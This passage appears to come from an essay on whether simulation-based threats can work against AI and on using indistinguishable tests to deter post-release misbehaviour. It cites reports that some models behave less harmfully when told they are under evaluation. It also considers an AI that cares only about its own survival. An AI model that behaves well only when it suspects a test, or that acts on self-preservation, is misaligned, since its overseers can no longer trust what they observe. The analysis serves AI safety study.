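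Whether the proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, as it did for Nozick's slave owner. A simulated AI gains compared with never having existed, even if it ends up on a server, but it loses almost everything compared with ruling the world it thought it had won. The proposal looks most like a threat when the AI cares only about its own survival, because Matolcsi would then switch off an uncooperative AI with a probability of at least 75%. An AI that refused all threats might accept the planets but still refuse to cooperate when he threatened to switch it off.

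Developers already test AI systems in artificial situations. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* shows in a formal model that tests can discipline an AI's behaviour after its release, and that with enough tests this works as well as the developer likes. For example, an AI that can't tell tests from real use and can't remember earlier tasks has to treat both the same way. If it would gain 100 by misbehaving in real use and lose 2 each time it misbehaved in a test, misbehaving stops being worthwhile once there are more than 50 tests for every real task.

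An AI that never considered whether it was in a test or simulation would be safe from threats by distant simulators, but its developers couldn't use the possibility of a test to deter it from misbehaving. They might try to make it consider only their own tests and not other people's simulations. Even then, the effect could vary between models. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports that telling Claude Sonnet 4 it was in an evaluation reduced its harmful behaviour as much as a high audit probability did. When told the same thing, DeepSeek's R1 improved only partly, and Claude Opus 4 hardly changed.
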